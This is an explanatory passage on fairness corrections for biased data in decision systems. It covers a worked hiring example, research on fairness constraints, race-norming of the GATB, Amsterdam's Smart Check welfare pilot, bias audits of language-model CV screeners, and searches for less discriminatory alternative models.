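In the hiring example with faulty ratings, supervisors recorded 300 successes in group B and marked down another 210 people who had done good work. The firm's system selected 300 people from the group. Suppose the firm replaces that system with a rule that selects 510 people, of whom 408 are good workers. Suppose also that the rule is equally likely to select good workers whether or not supervisors recognised them.

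| Group B (1,000 people) | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 | 510 |
| Selected, and a recorded success | 240 | 240 |
| Turned away, and a recorded failure | 640 | 430 |
| **Accuracy against the ratings** | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Selected, and a true success | 258 | 408 |
| Turned away, and a true failure | 448 | 388 |
| **Accuracy against true outcomes** | 70.6% | 79.6% |

The new rule selects 240 of the 300 good workers whom supervisors recognised and 168 of the 210 whom they marked down, which is 80% in each case. Judged against the ratings, those 168 selections count as mistakes, and the old rule's rejection of 192 good workers whom supervisors had marked down counts as correct. A firm that had only the ratings would see accuracy in group B fall by 21 points and would probably reject the new rule, even though that rule makes 90 fewer real mistakes.

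The gain comes from finding the overlooked good workers, which selecting more people does not by itself achieve. If the firm had kept its original 300 recruits and added 200 at random from the 700 it had turned away, it would have met demographic parity, with 500 people selected from each group. But only 72 of the extra 200 would have been good workers, and true accuracy would have fallen to 65.0%, because adding a person raises accuracy only if that person is more likely than not to do good work.

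Few real datasets allow this comparison, because it requires both a biased record and a better one. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance that has both, and trained models on the biased labels with several fairness methods at different strengths. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This result comes from one dataset, but it shows that a developer who compares methods on a biased record may choose the wrong method.

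Wick, Panda and Tristan found the same reversal in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using simulations in which they could vary the amount of bias. In one experiment, they treated the rearrests recorded in the COMPAS data as the truth and generated a second set of labels biased against one group. They also removed cases from the test data until the two groups had equal base rates. Models trained to give both groups similar selection rates then predicted the original labels better than an ordinary model did, and their advantage grew as the bias increased.

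When Wick and colleagues kept the groups' different base rates, the same models started out less accurate than the ordinary one and overtook it only once the added bias was large enough. Demographic parity corrected one error in the data but introduced another by treating the groups' base rates as equal, and its effect on accuracy depended on which error was larger.

### When a constraint can find the better rule

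These experiments judged the models against unbiased labels, which developers seldom have. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a developer could find the truly best rule from the biased record alone. In their model, the best rule selects the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate η in both. The groups therefore have equal true base rates. The record is correct for group A, but in group B each true success is recorded as a failure with probability ν, regardless of the person's other characteristics.

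Suppose η is 20% and ν is 50%. Of the people the best rule selects from group B, 80% succeed, but only 40% are recorded as successes. A developer who maximises accuracy on the record will therefore reject everyone in group B.

Now suppose that she must also give both groups the same hit rate (equal opportunity). If she rejects everyone in group B, its hit rate is zero, so she must reject everyone in group A too. That would cost a lot of accuracy, because the record for group A is sound. The truly best rule still passes the test on the biased record, since random mislabelling removes the same proportion of successes from the people it selects as from those it rejects. Blum and Stangl proved that it is also the most accurate rule that passes, provided that

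**(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0**

where r is group B's share of the population. With equal groups and the rates above, the left side is 0.2, so the method works. If group B is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, it works for any ν below 100%. The proof assumes unlimited data.

Blum and Stangl's result also covers records that are missing some of group B's successes, but it does not extend to every fairness test. Error-rate balance fails when successes are mislabelled, because good workers whom supervisors marked down count as false positives and make the best rule look unfair. Demographic parity fails when successes are missing. If half of each group is suitable but half of group B's suitable people are absent from the data, a perfect rule selects half of group A and only a third of the remaining people in group B. Blum and Stangl also reject parity for mislabelled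 data, but their case seems weaker there because everyone is still in the data and the best rule still selects equal shares of both groups.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other data distributions and other kinds of model, provided the best rule is itself fair and robust.

In the hiring example, requiring equal opportunity would not have corrected the firm's hiring rule. Measured by the ratings, the old and new rules both have a hit rate of 80% in each group. The new rule agrees less often with the ratings, so a developer using this method would keep the old one. The method fails because the supervisors' mistakes were related to the old rule's decisions. They had marked down 7% of the good workers it selected and 76% of the good workers it rejected, as might happen if the system had learned the supervisors' prejudices.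 Corbett-Davies and Goel are therefore right that constraints do not generally correct label bias, although they can under the conditions that Blum and Stangl describe.

Another explanation of the trade-off is that the recorded outcomes are correct but the inputs are less informative about one group. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) give an example with exam scores in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*. Half of each group is qualified. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average, so qualified and unqualified people are harder to tell apart in the disadvantaged group.

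The most accurate pass mark is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. These marks wrongly reject 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's mark to 2 gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of passing, but it also raises the share of unqualified people who pass in the disadvantaged group from 6.7% to 15.9%. That group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

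Dutta and colleagues prove that one can always construct "ideal" data on which a fair rule of this kind is also the most accurate. In the example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would average 0 instead of 1, and a pass mark of 2 would be best for both groups. Many different sets of ideal data can meet the conditions, and the proof does not show that any of them describes people's real abilities. Their more practical result is that collecting another input reduces the trade-off if it adds information about the outcome that the existing inputs lack. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second exam, independent of the first and also with a standard deviation of 1, on which its unqualified people average 1 and its qualified people average 2. Equalising the hit rates then adds 1.6 points to the group's error rate instead of 2.4. An employer could achieve something similar by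 interviewing applicants whose résumés describe them poorly.

### When a constraint does not suit the error

A fairness constraint imposed on faulty data can fail to produce even the equality it requires. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) studied a firm that accepts people who score above a threshold. The firm uses faulty data to choose the most profitable threshold that passes a fairness test. They then examined whether its decisions would still pass that test on correct data.

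| Error in the data | Equal selection rates | Equal hit rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group appear unqualified | Still hold | Still hold | Fail |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group appear qualified | Still hold | Generally fail | Still hold |
| Inputs make the disadvantaged group look less qualified | Generally fail | Generally fail | Generally fail |

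The pattern follows from which people each test counts. If some qualified people are recorded as unqualified, the remaining recorded successes are still typical of qualified people, so comparing hit rates still works. But the recorded failures now include qualified people, which distorts false positive rates. For the same reason, mismeasured inputs do not affect a test of equal hit rates if they occur only among unqualified people, or a test of equal false positive rates if they occur only among qualified people. The results for mislabelled people assume that the same proportion of qualified people is mislabelled at every score, which is not true of the supervisors' errors in the hiring example.

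Decisions can be poor even when a test still holds. When qualified members of the disadvantaged group appear unqualified, the firm sets its thresholds too high for both groups. It therefore also rejects qualified applicants from the advantaged group, and its profit falls.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on US credit scores. They treated the recorded repayment rates as true, then lowered the rates for Black borrowers in the training data. Even with fairly little bias, the rule that maximised profit on the altered data excluded all Black applicants. Each fairness constraint prevented this. But when a lender required equal false positive rates, the actual gap in those rates reached up to about four percentage points, compared with less than one when the data were accurate. With heavy bias, this lender could also make more profit than one with no constraint. A constraint can therefore increase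 profit when the data are biased, even if it doesn't achieve the equality it requires.

A fairness constraint can overcorrect when people are missing from the training data. When Wick and colleagues removed some of one group's successes from the training data, two methods that enforced fairness using those data overcompensated and disadvantaged the other group. A method that enforced equal selection rates on a large, representative set of people without recorded outcomes avoided this.

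Reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight than others, was one of the methods that overshot. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines these experiments, concludes instead that reweighing corrects for missing people but not for wrong labels. In Blum and Stangl's model, however, reweighing can correct either error alone, but not both together. If some successes are mislabelled and some failures are missing, the group's recorded success rate can look normal, in which case reweighing changes nothing.

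### Four public programs

In some applications, correction has reduced accuracy very little, even as measured against the original record. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which a program can help only a limited number of people or places. Three came from work with public agencies. The fourth was a hypothetical program based on public data from DonorsChoose, a site where American teachers raise money for their classrooms.

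| Program | Recorded outcome treated as the truth | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious violation found on inspection | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for school students in El Salvador | Student did not return the following year | Students who were over-age for their grade, and others |
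| Help for DonorsChoose projects | Project missed its funding goal | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalize hit rates while keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on a later one. Before the adjustment, hit rates differed greatly. In Kansas, the share of people returning to jail whom the model identified was about 50% higher among white people than among non-white people. The largest disparity, in El Salvador, was as much as 250%.

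The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any program. In an initial test of many models on the Kansas data, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the losses in precision were small because the programs had few places. El Salvador's program would have selected 10,000 students out of about 300,000. With so few places, many people just below the threshold also have the recorded outcome, so a program can replace people from one group with people from another and lose little precision. They expect larger losses where programs have more places or where the data predict much less well for one group. They tested only equal hit rates, and did not examine how correcting disparities in one attribute, such as race, might affect disparities in another, such as sex.

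The results differ from the bail study's partly because the two studies use different units. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, and a court detains 300 people, including 100 of those 200. If violent crime by released defendants rises by 9%, the court has missed nine more people, and its precision has fallen three percentage points, from 33% to 30%. A one-point fall would mean a 3% rise in violent crime. The bail study also imposed different fairness tests and selected a much larger share of people, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

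The four programs also relied on records of varying quality. Jail bookings depend on policing as well as on a person's need for mental health care, and San Jose can record violations only in buildings it inspects. A small loss of accuracy, measured against such records, does not show that the adjusted program reaches the right people. El Salvador's records of students leaving school are closer to what its ministry wanted to prevent, though the researchers could test that program on only a few school years.

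## Ways of correcting a system, and what happened when they were tried

A developer can correct a system by changing its inputs, the outcome it predicts, the weight of each training case, the goal of the training, or the rule that turns scores into decisions.

| Correction | What it needs | What the developer does | What results | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the group variable | Ordinary training data | Removes race, sex or another trait from the inputs | Scores that make no direct use of the trait | Other inputs stand in for it, or scores become less accurate for one group |
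| Changing the predicted outcome | A better measure of the true outcome | Retrains the model to predict that measure | A different ranking of people | The new measure has faults of its own |
| Reweighting training cases | The group and recorded outcome of each training case | Makes some cases count more than others | A model trained as if the groups had equal base rates | The balance does not carry over to new people |
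| Constraining training | The same, and a chosen fairness test | Penalises gaps between groups during training | A model with a smaller gap on that test | Gaps grow on other tests or for other groups |
| Setting thresholds or scores by group | Finished scores and each new person's group | Uses separate cutoffs or adds points | The same model with different decisions | People with equal scores get different treatment, which may be illegal |

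### Changing the inputs

Leaving out race or sex is the simplest correction, but it often achieves little because other inputs can stand in for the missing one. In the hiring example, supervisors rated 50% of group A and 30% of group B as successes. Suppose that these rates are the same in every part of the city, but that 90% of group A lives in the south and 90% of group B in the north. The success rate is then 48% in the south and 32% in the north. If a model scores people by these area rates alone, the average score is 46.4% for group A and 33.6% for group B. The gap is 12.8 points, almost two-thirds of the original 20, even though group membership was not an input.

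The firm could leave out people's districts too, but a model with a hundred inputs can combine many weak clues to the same effect, and some of those inputs may help to predict good work. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor suggested another approach in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The developer includes the group variable during training, so the model learns that district makes no difference once group is taken into account. She then scores all new applicants using the same average value for group, and everyone in the example scores 40%. This stops district from standing in for group, but the groups' average scores can still differ. For example, group B will score lower if fewer of its members hold a certificate that goes with better ratings in both groups.

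A risk score that leaves out sex can overstate women's risk, as Corbett-Davies and Goel noted. Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same age and criminal history, and 400 of the 800 men and 60 of the 200 women reoffend. A model that leaves out sex gives everyone a risk of 46%. This is four points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women, because most of the defendants are men. A judge who detained everyone with an estimated risk above 40% would detain all the women, although their actual risk is 30%.

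Including sex in the model corrects this only if the records are reliable. If police arrest women less readily than men for the same offences, a model that includes sex will underestimate women's risk relative to men's.

### Changing what the model learns

The most direct way to correct label bias is to use a better outcome measure. The makers of the care-management algorithm did this when they replaced predicted cost with an index that included health. A firm that has only supervisors' ratings would first have to collect other data.

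Reweighting uses the existing record but changes how much each case counts. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012), gave every combination of group g and recorded outcome y the weight

**w(g, y) = P(G=g) × P(Y=y) / P(G=g, Y=y)**

The numerator is how common the combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. In the hiring example, each group makes up half of the recruits, and 40% of all recruits are recorded as successes.

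| | Number of people | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, success | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Group A, failure | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
| Group B, success | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Group B, failure | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

After weighting, both groups have a success rate of 40%, so a person's group no longer helps the model predict success. But the model can still learn that people with the certificate do better, and if group B has fewer of them, group B's average score will still be lower. The weights also fit only the people in the training data, so the correction may be too weak or too strong if the next year's applicants differ from them.

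A developer who constrains training builds the fairness test into the model's goal. Training normally searches for the model with the fewest errors. She can instead make it minimise

**error rate + λ × gap between groups**

where λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model has an error rate of 12% and a gap of 20 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 15% and a gap of 5 points. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.14 and 0.155, so training favours the first model. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.22 and 0.175, and it favours the second.

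The penalty covers only the gaps the developer thought to include. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women are groups of equal size, and a system selects all the Black men and white women but no one else. It passes tests for equal selection rates by race and by sex because it selects half of each race and half of each sex, even though it excludes two groups entirely. A developer can add a test for every combination of traits, but with many traits the groups become too small to measure reliably.

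### Changing the decisions

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust how its scores are used. If the cutoff is 60, lowering it to 50 for one group passes the same people as adding ten points to every score in that group. Rodolfa and colleagues used separate cutoffs in their four public programs. Separate cutoffs give the most direct control over the result, and staff can adjust them later without retraining the model.

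However, this correction requires knowing the group of every person the system scores. People may have reason to misreport their group, and anyone who compares two files can see that the same score led to different decisions. American employment offices faced both the practical and the political problems when they adjusted test scores by race in the 1980s.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supplied the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to state offices that refer job seekers to employers. It measured cognitive, perceptual and motor abilities. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a critical history from 1994, Gottfredson recounts that by 1980 the service had concluded from extensive research that the test helped predict performance in almost every job. But Black test-takers scored on average about one standard deviation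 below white test-takers, which put the average Black score at about the 16th percentile of white scores. The gap for Hispanic test-takers was about half as large. The service feared that employers would avoid a test that exposed them to discrimination claims.

It therefore compared applicants only with others in their own group: Black, Hispanic, or everyone else. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. The offices referred people to employers in order of these percentiles. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group, and applicants did not know there were separate scales.

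The Justice Department considered the practice discrimination against everyone whose scores the service had not raised, and it threatened to sue. In 1986 the two agencies agreed to stop expanding the system until a National Research Council committee had reviewed it.

*Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 National Academies report, put the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings at 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. About 90% of the jobs studied had correlations between 0.20 and 0.40. With a correlation of 0.30, a person at the 16th percentile on the test still has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and a person at the 84th percentile has a 62% chance.

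A given test score predicted about the same job performance for each group, and where the predictions differed, they tended to slightly overestimate Black workers' performance. The committee was concerned about good workers who scored badly. A test that predicts performance only weakly puts many good workers below the cutoff in every group, but it does this to a larger share of them in a group with lower average scores.

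It illustrated this with data from 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who were already employed when they took the test. Gottfredson later used the same data to simulate raising Black carpenters' scores until good workers of both races had about the same chance of passing.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters | Black carpenters, scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 | 14 |
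| Good workers who failed | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Poor workers who failed | 11 | 24 | 12 |
| **Precision** | 87% | 62% | 45% |
| **Hit rate** | 85% | 50% | 88% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 17% | 59% |

The first two columns show the same conflict that ProPublica and Northpointe argued over 27 years later. The test favoured Black carpenters if judged by precision, because a larger share of those who passed turned out to be poor workers, but it was unfair to them if judged by hit rate, because it failed half of the good ones. These percentages are rough, because the sample included only 16 good Black workers, and they depend on supervisors having rated both races fairly.

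The committee gave more weight to the hit rate. It argued that a test's inadequacies should not fall more heavily on groups that already bore the effects of discrimination. It also worked out how large a correction this principle calls for. Let m be the gap between two groups' average scores and r the correlation between score and performance, with all quantities in standard deviations. If the same score predicts the same performance in both groups, their average performance differs by only r × m. Among people who perform equally well, the remaining gap in average test scores is

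**m − r × (r × m) = (1 − r²) × m**

That is the number of points to add. With r at 0.30, the committee's correction removes 91% of the gap, almost as much as the Employment Service's separate percentiles did. If the test predicted perfectly, the correction would remove none of the gap. The correction is therefore needed because the test is weak, and a better test would need a smaller one.

The committee compared referral rules using a case in which offices refer 20% of white applicants, the groups' average scores differ by 0.9 standard deviations, and the correlation within each group is 0.20.

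| Rule | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4% | 0.22 |
| Percentiles within each group | 20% | 0.20 |
| Committee's adjustment, (1 − r²) × m | 19% | 0.20 |

The gain from testing is proportional to the correlation, so adjustment loses about a tenth of that gain. The loss was about a fifth when the committee assumed that the test overestimated Black workers' performance, as its data suggested it might. The committee thought that even a small loss could matter to an employer with ten or twenty candidates for each job, but not to one with three.

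The committee rejected two alternatives that would have avoided adjusting scores. One was to refer people at random from everyone who scored above a low minimum, which lost much of the test's value and still referred far fewer minority applicants. The other was to choose questions on which Black and white people did about equally well. Illinois had used this method for its insurance agents' exam since 1985, after the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued on behalf of five Black candidates, but the gap in scores had narrowed only modestly. The questions with the smallest gaps tend to be very easy or very hard, so they distinguish poorly between candidates in the middle.

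The committee recommended continuing to adjust scores, but openly. Employers would receive each applicant's percentile within a named group and an estimate of the applicant's chance of being an above-average worker. The committee also proposed referring everyone who qualified on either raw or adjusted scores, so that no white applicant would lose a referral. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would get six. This leaves the hard choice to the employer, because referring more applicants does not create more jobs.

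Many personnel researchers objected. Some, including Gottfredson, thought the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding. They pointed out that the measured unfairness depends on where one draws the line between good and poor workers. They also objected that the committee treated everyone above the line as equally able, although good white workers tended to outperform good Black ones. In Gottfredson's simulation, 18 more Black carpenters pass, but only six of them are good workers.

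Critics also argued that adjusting scores did not fit the problem, because the test wrongly rejects low scorers of every race and adjustment does nothing for a good white worker with a low score. Among Black and Hispanic applicants, it most often helps those who already scored fairly well, because offices refer people from the top of the list. The objection is sound if fairness means correcting the test's error for each person. But the committee was trying to equalise the risk of error between groups, which adjustment does achieve.

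Part of the argument was over how well the test predicts performance, which critics said the committee had understated. If the correlation were actually 0.50, the committee's formula would remove 75% of the gap instead of 91%, and employers would lose more by ignoring the test's ranking.

The committee's definition of fairness entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that Congress passed in 1990 and the president vetoed. When the public learned of it, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that their bill would create quotas, accepted a ban on adjusting scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 passed with bipartisan support. As quoted in a Mondaq summary of employment law, the act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies regardless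 of the size of the adjustment or the quality of the test.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Between 2022 and 2023, Amsterdam tried reweighting on a system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly examined the project, with the city's cooperation. According to their account, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigating officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. More than half of investigations find no wrongdoing.

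The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, because they have to repay any overpayment. The city estimated that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

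The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The recorded outcome was whether staff had considered the case worth investigating, a judgement that the city admitted was open to interpretation.

*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of Lighthouse Reports' investigation, lists several measures on which the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently.

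| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (**false positive rate**) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the second, one minus precision, as too concerned with efficiency. By the second measure, the model produced worse results for Dutch applicants.

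The third measure equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. Based on the figures above, that share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants therefore fared only about 30% worse on the city's measure, compared with 70% worse on the false positive rate. Even if the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

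In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's mistakes.

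The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and among the other cases it did the reverse. The two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents. It also had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained.

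Before the live pilot, *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model.

| More often wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
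|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men | Men | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with children were also at a disadvantage. The model flagged more people than the city had intended, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

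The model may have flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city's threshold was a score of 0.56, which would correspond to a real chance of only about 9% if half of the training cases and 7% of applicants were worth investigating. A higher threshold would have corrected for this.

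The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those in the old investigations, which could have made the weights overcorrect. The reversal may also be partly due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

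The city's own account is more favourable. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports used the city's own counts, which supports its less favourable verdict on performance, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Given the pilot's size, "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the findings on bias.

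The people the system would score had opposed it well before then. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It objected to using traits such as year of birth to assess risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

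Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project, because the city had not shown a benefit large enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped it because he could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city council supported the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

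Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said this was itself a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always held this view. The council's objection did not depend on whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased, and better weights would not have resolved it.

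### Language models that screen applicants

Some employers now ask a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, to score job applications or recommend whom to interview. If an employer has no record of how earlier applicants performed, an auditor cannot use any test that needs recorded outcomes, and the employer has no training cases of its own to reweight.

Auditors therefore often use paired applications, in which they give the model the same CV twice, changing only the name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the answers. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs, the model recommends interviewing only the man 45 times and only the woman 15 times. The interview rate is then three percentage points higher for men, but the model's answer changed for 60 CVs. An auditor who reports only the difference in rates will miss half of these cases.

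In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several leading models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, the differences would change a person's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

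Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a different pattern that year in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because the models could infer race from clues such as the college a person had attended. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either.

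Karvonen and Marks's correction changes the lists of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent a CV. They compared these numbers for otherwise similar CVs that differed in the applicant's race or sex, and found a direction in the numbers associated with each trait. Whenever the model then processed an application, they set the application's position along each direction to a neutral value. This usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5, with little effect on the model's other abilities. An employer can use this correction only if it can change the model's internal numbers, which is not possible with most commercial models accessed over the internet.

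The correction resembles leaving out the group variable, but it also removes some of what the model infers from stand-ins for that variable. Both methods have the same limit. A model that gives both CVs in every pair the same score may still penalize something more common in one group, such as a career break to care for children, because both CVs contain it. Finding out whether that penalty is justified would require recorded outcomes showing how people with such breaks perform.

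## Choosing among models that are about equally accurate

A developer who trains many models on the same data will usually find several that are about equally accurate but select different people. She can sometimes narrow the gap between groups by choosing among them, without reweighting cases or setting separate cutoffs. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) discuss this as model multiplicity. As *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) summarises their definition, it occurs when models have equivalent accuracy on a task but differ in how they work internally. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that such models almost always exist, so businesses using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to look for fairer ones.

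### Why equally accurate models select different people

Training involves many arbitrary choices. Some methods use random numbers, and most produce a slightly different model if the developer leaves out a few cases. Inputs also carry overlapping information. One hiring model may rely on a certificate and another on years of experience. Both may predict ratings equally well, even though the two groups differ more in certificates than in experience.

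Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, not which people it is wrong about. Two models that are each wrong about 16% of people can disagree about up to 32% if they are never wrong about the same person.

Suppose the firm in the hiring example trains two more models. Model X is its current system, and each model selects 800 of the 2,000 recruits.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
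| Selected from group A | 500 | 470 | 430 |
| Of these, recorded successes | 400 | 385 | 358 |
| Selected from group B | 300 | 330 | 370 |
| Of these, recorded successes | 240 | 255 | 272 |
| **Accuracy** | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| **Selection rates, A and B** | 50% and 30% | 47% and 33% | 43% and 37% |
| **B's rate as a share of A's** | 60% | 70% | 86% |

Compared with Model X, Model Y selects 30 fewer people from group A and 30 more from group B. In both sets of 30, half were recorded successes, so the number of mistakes stays the same. The general trade-off between accuracy and equality applies to the best possible models, and X was not one of them. Model Z narrows the gap further and is the only one to meet the 80 percent rule, but with it the firm would recruit 630 successes instead of 640.

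### How a search works

Under US law on disparate impact, a business may be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would have served its purpose. A search for such an alternative has five steps.

1. **Fix the purpose.** The developer decides what the model should predict and how she will measure its performance.
2. **Train many candidates.** She varies the training sample, the inputs and the model's settings. The candidates need not use group membership, but she needs to know or estimate each person's group to measure disparities.
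3. **Plot accuracy against disparity.** She can discard any candidate if another is at least as accurate and has a smaller gap. Here, Y eliminates X.
4. **Set a tolerance.** If she accepts no loss of accuracy, she chooses Y. If she accepts a loss of one percentage point, she can choose Z. Setting the tolerance before seeing the results stops her from fitting it to a model she already prefers.
5. **Test the chosen model on new data.** She uses people whose records played no part in training the candidates or choosing between them.

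Lenders carry out these steps very differently, according to Upturn, a group that helped write *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which drew on 35 interviews. Some participants described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original model's. Participants attributed some of this variation to a lack of clear guidance from regulators.

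The first step matters because two equally accurate models may not be equally useful. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) considers a lender that loses L if a borrower defaults and earns R if she repays. The lender makes the most profit by lending whenever the chance of repayment is at least L/(L + R). If L is $10,000 and R is $2,000, this threshold is about 83%. If a model approved 20 more people who would repay and 20 more who would default, its accuracy would not change, but the lender would make $160,000 less.

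Gillis and colleagues count a model as an alternative only if neither its false positive rate nor its false negative rate is higher than the original model's. Their method searches linear models, which add up weighted inputs. It either finds the least discriminatory one that meets these limits or proves that none of them can reduce the disparity within those limits. A different type of model or an additional input might still do better.

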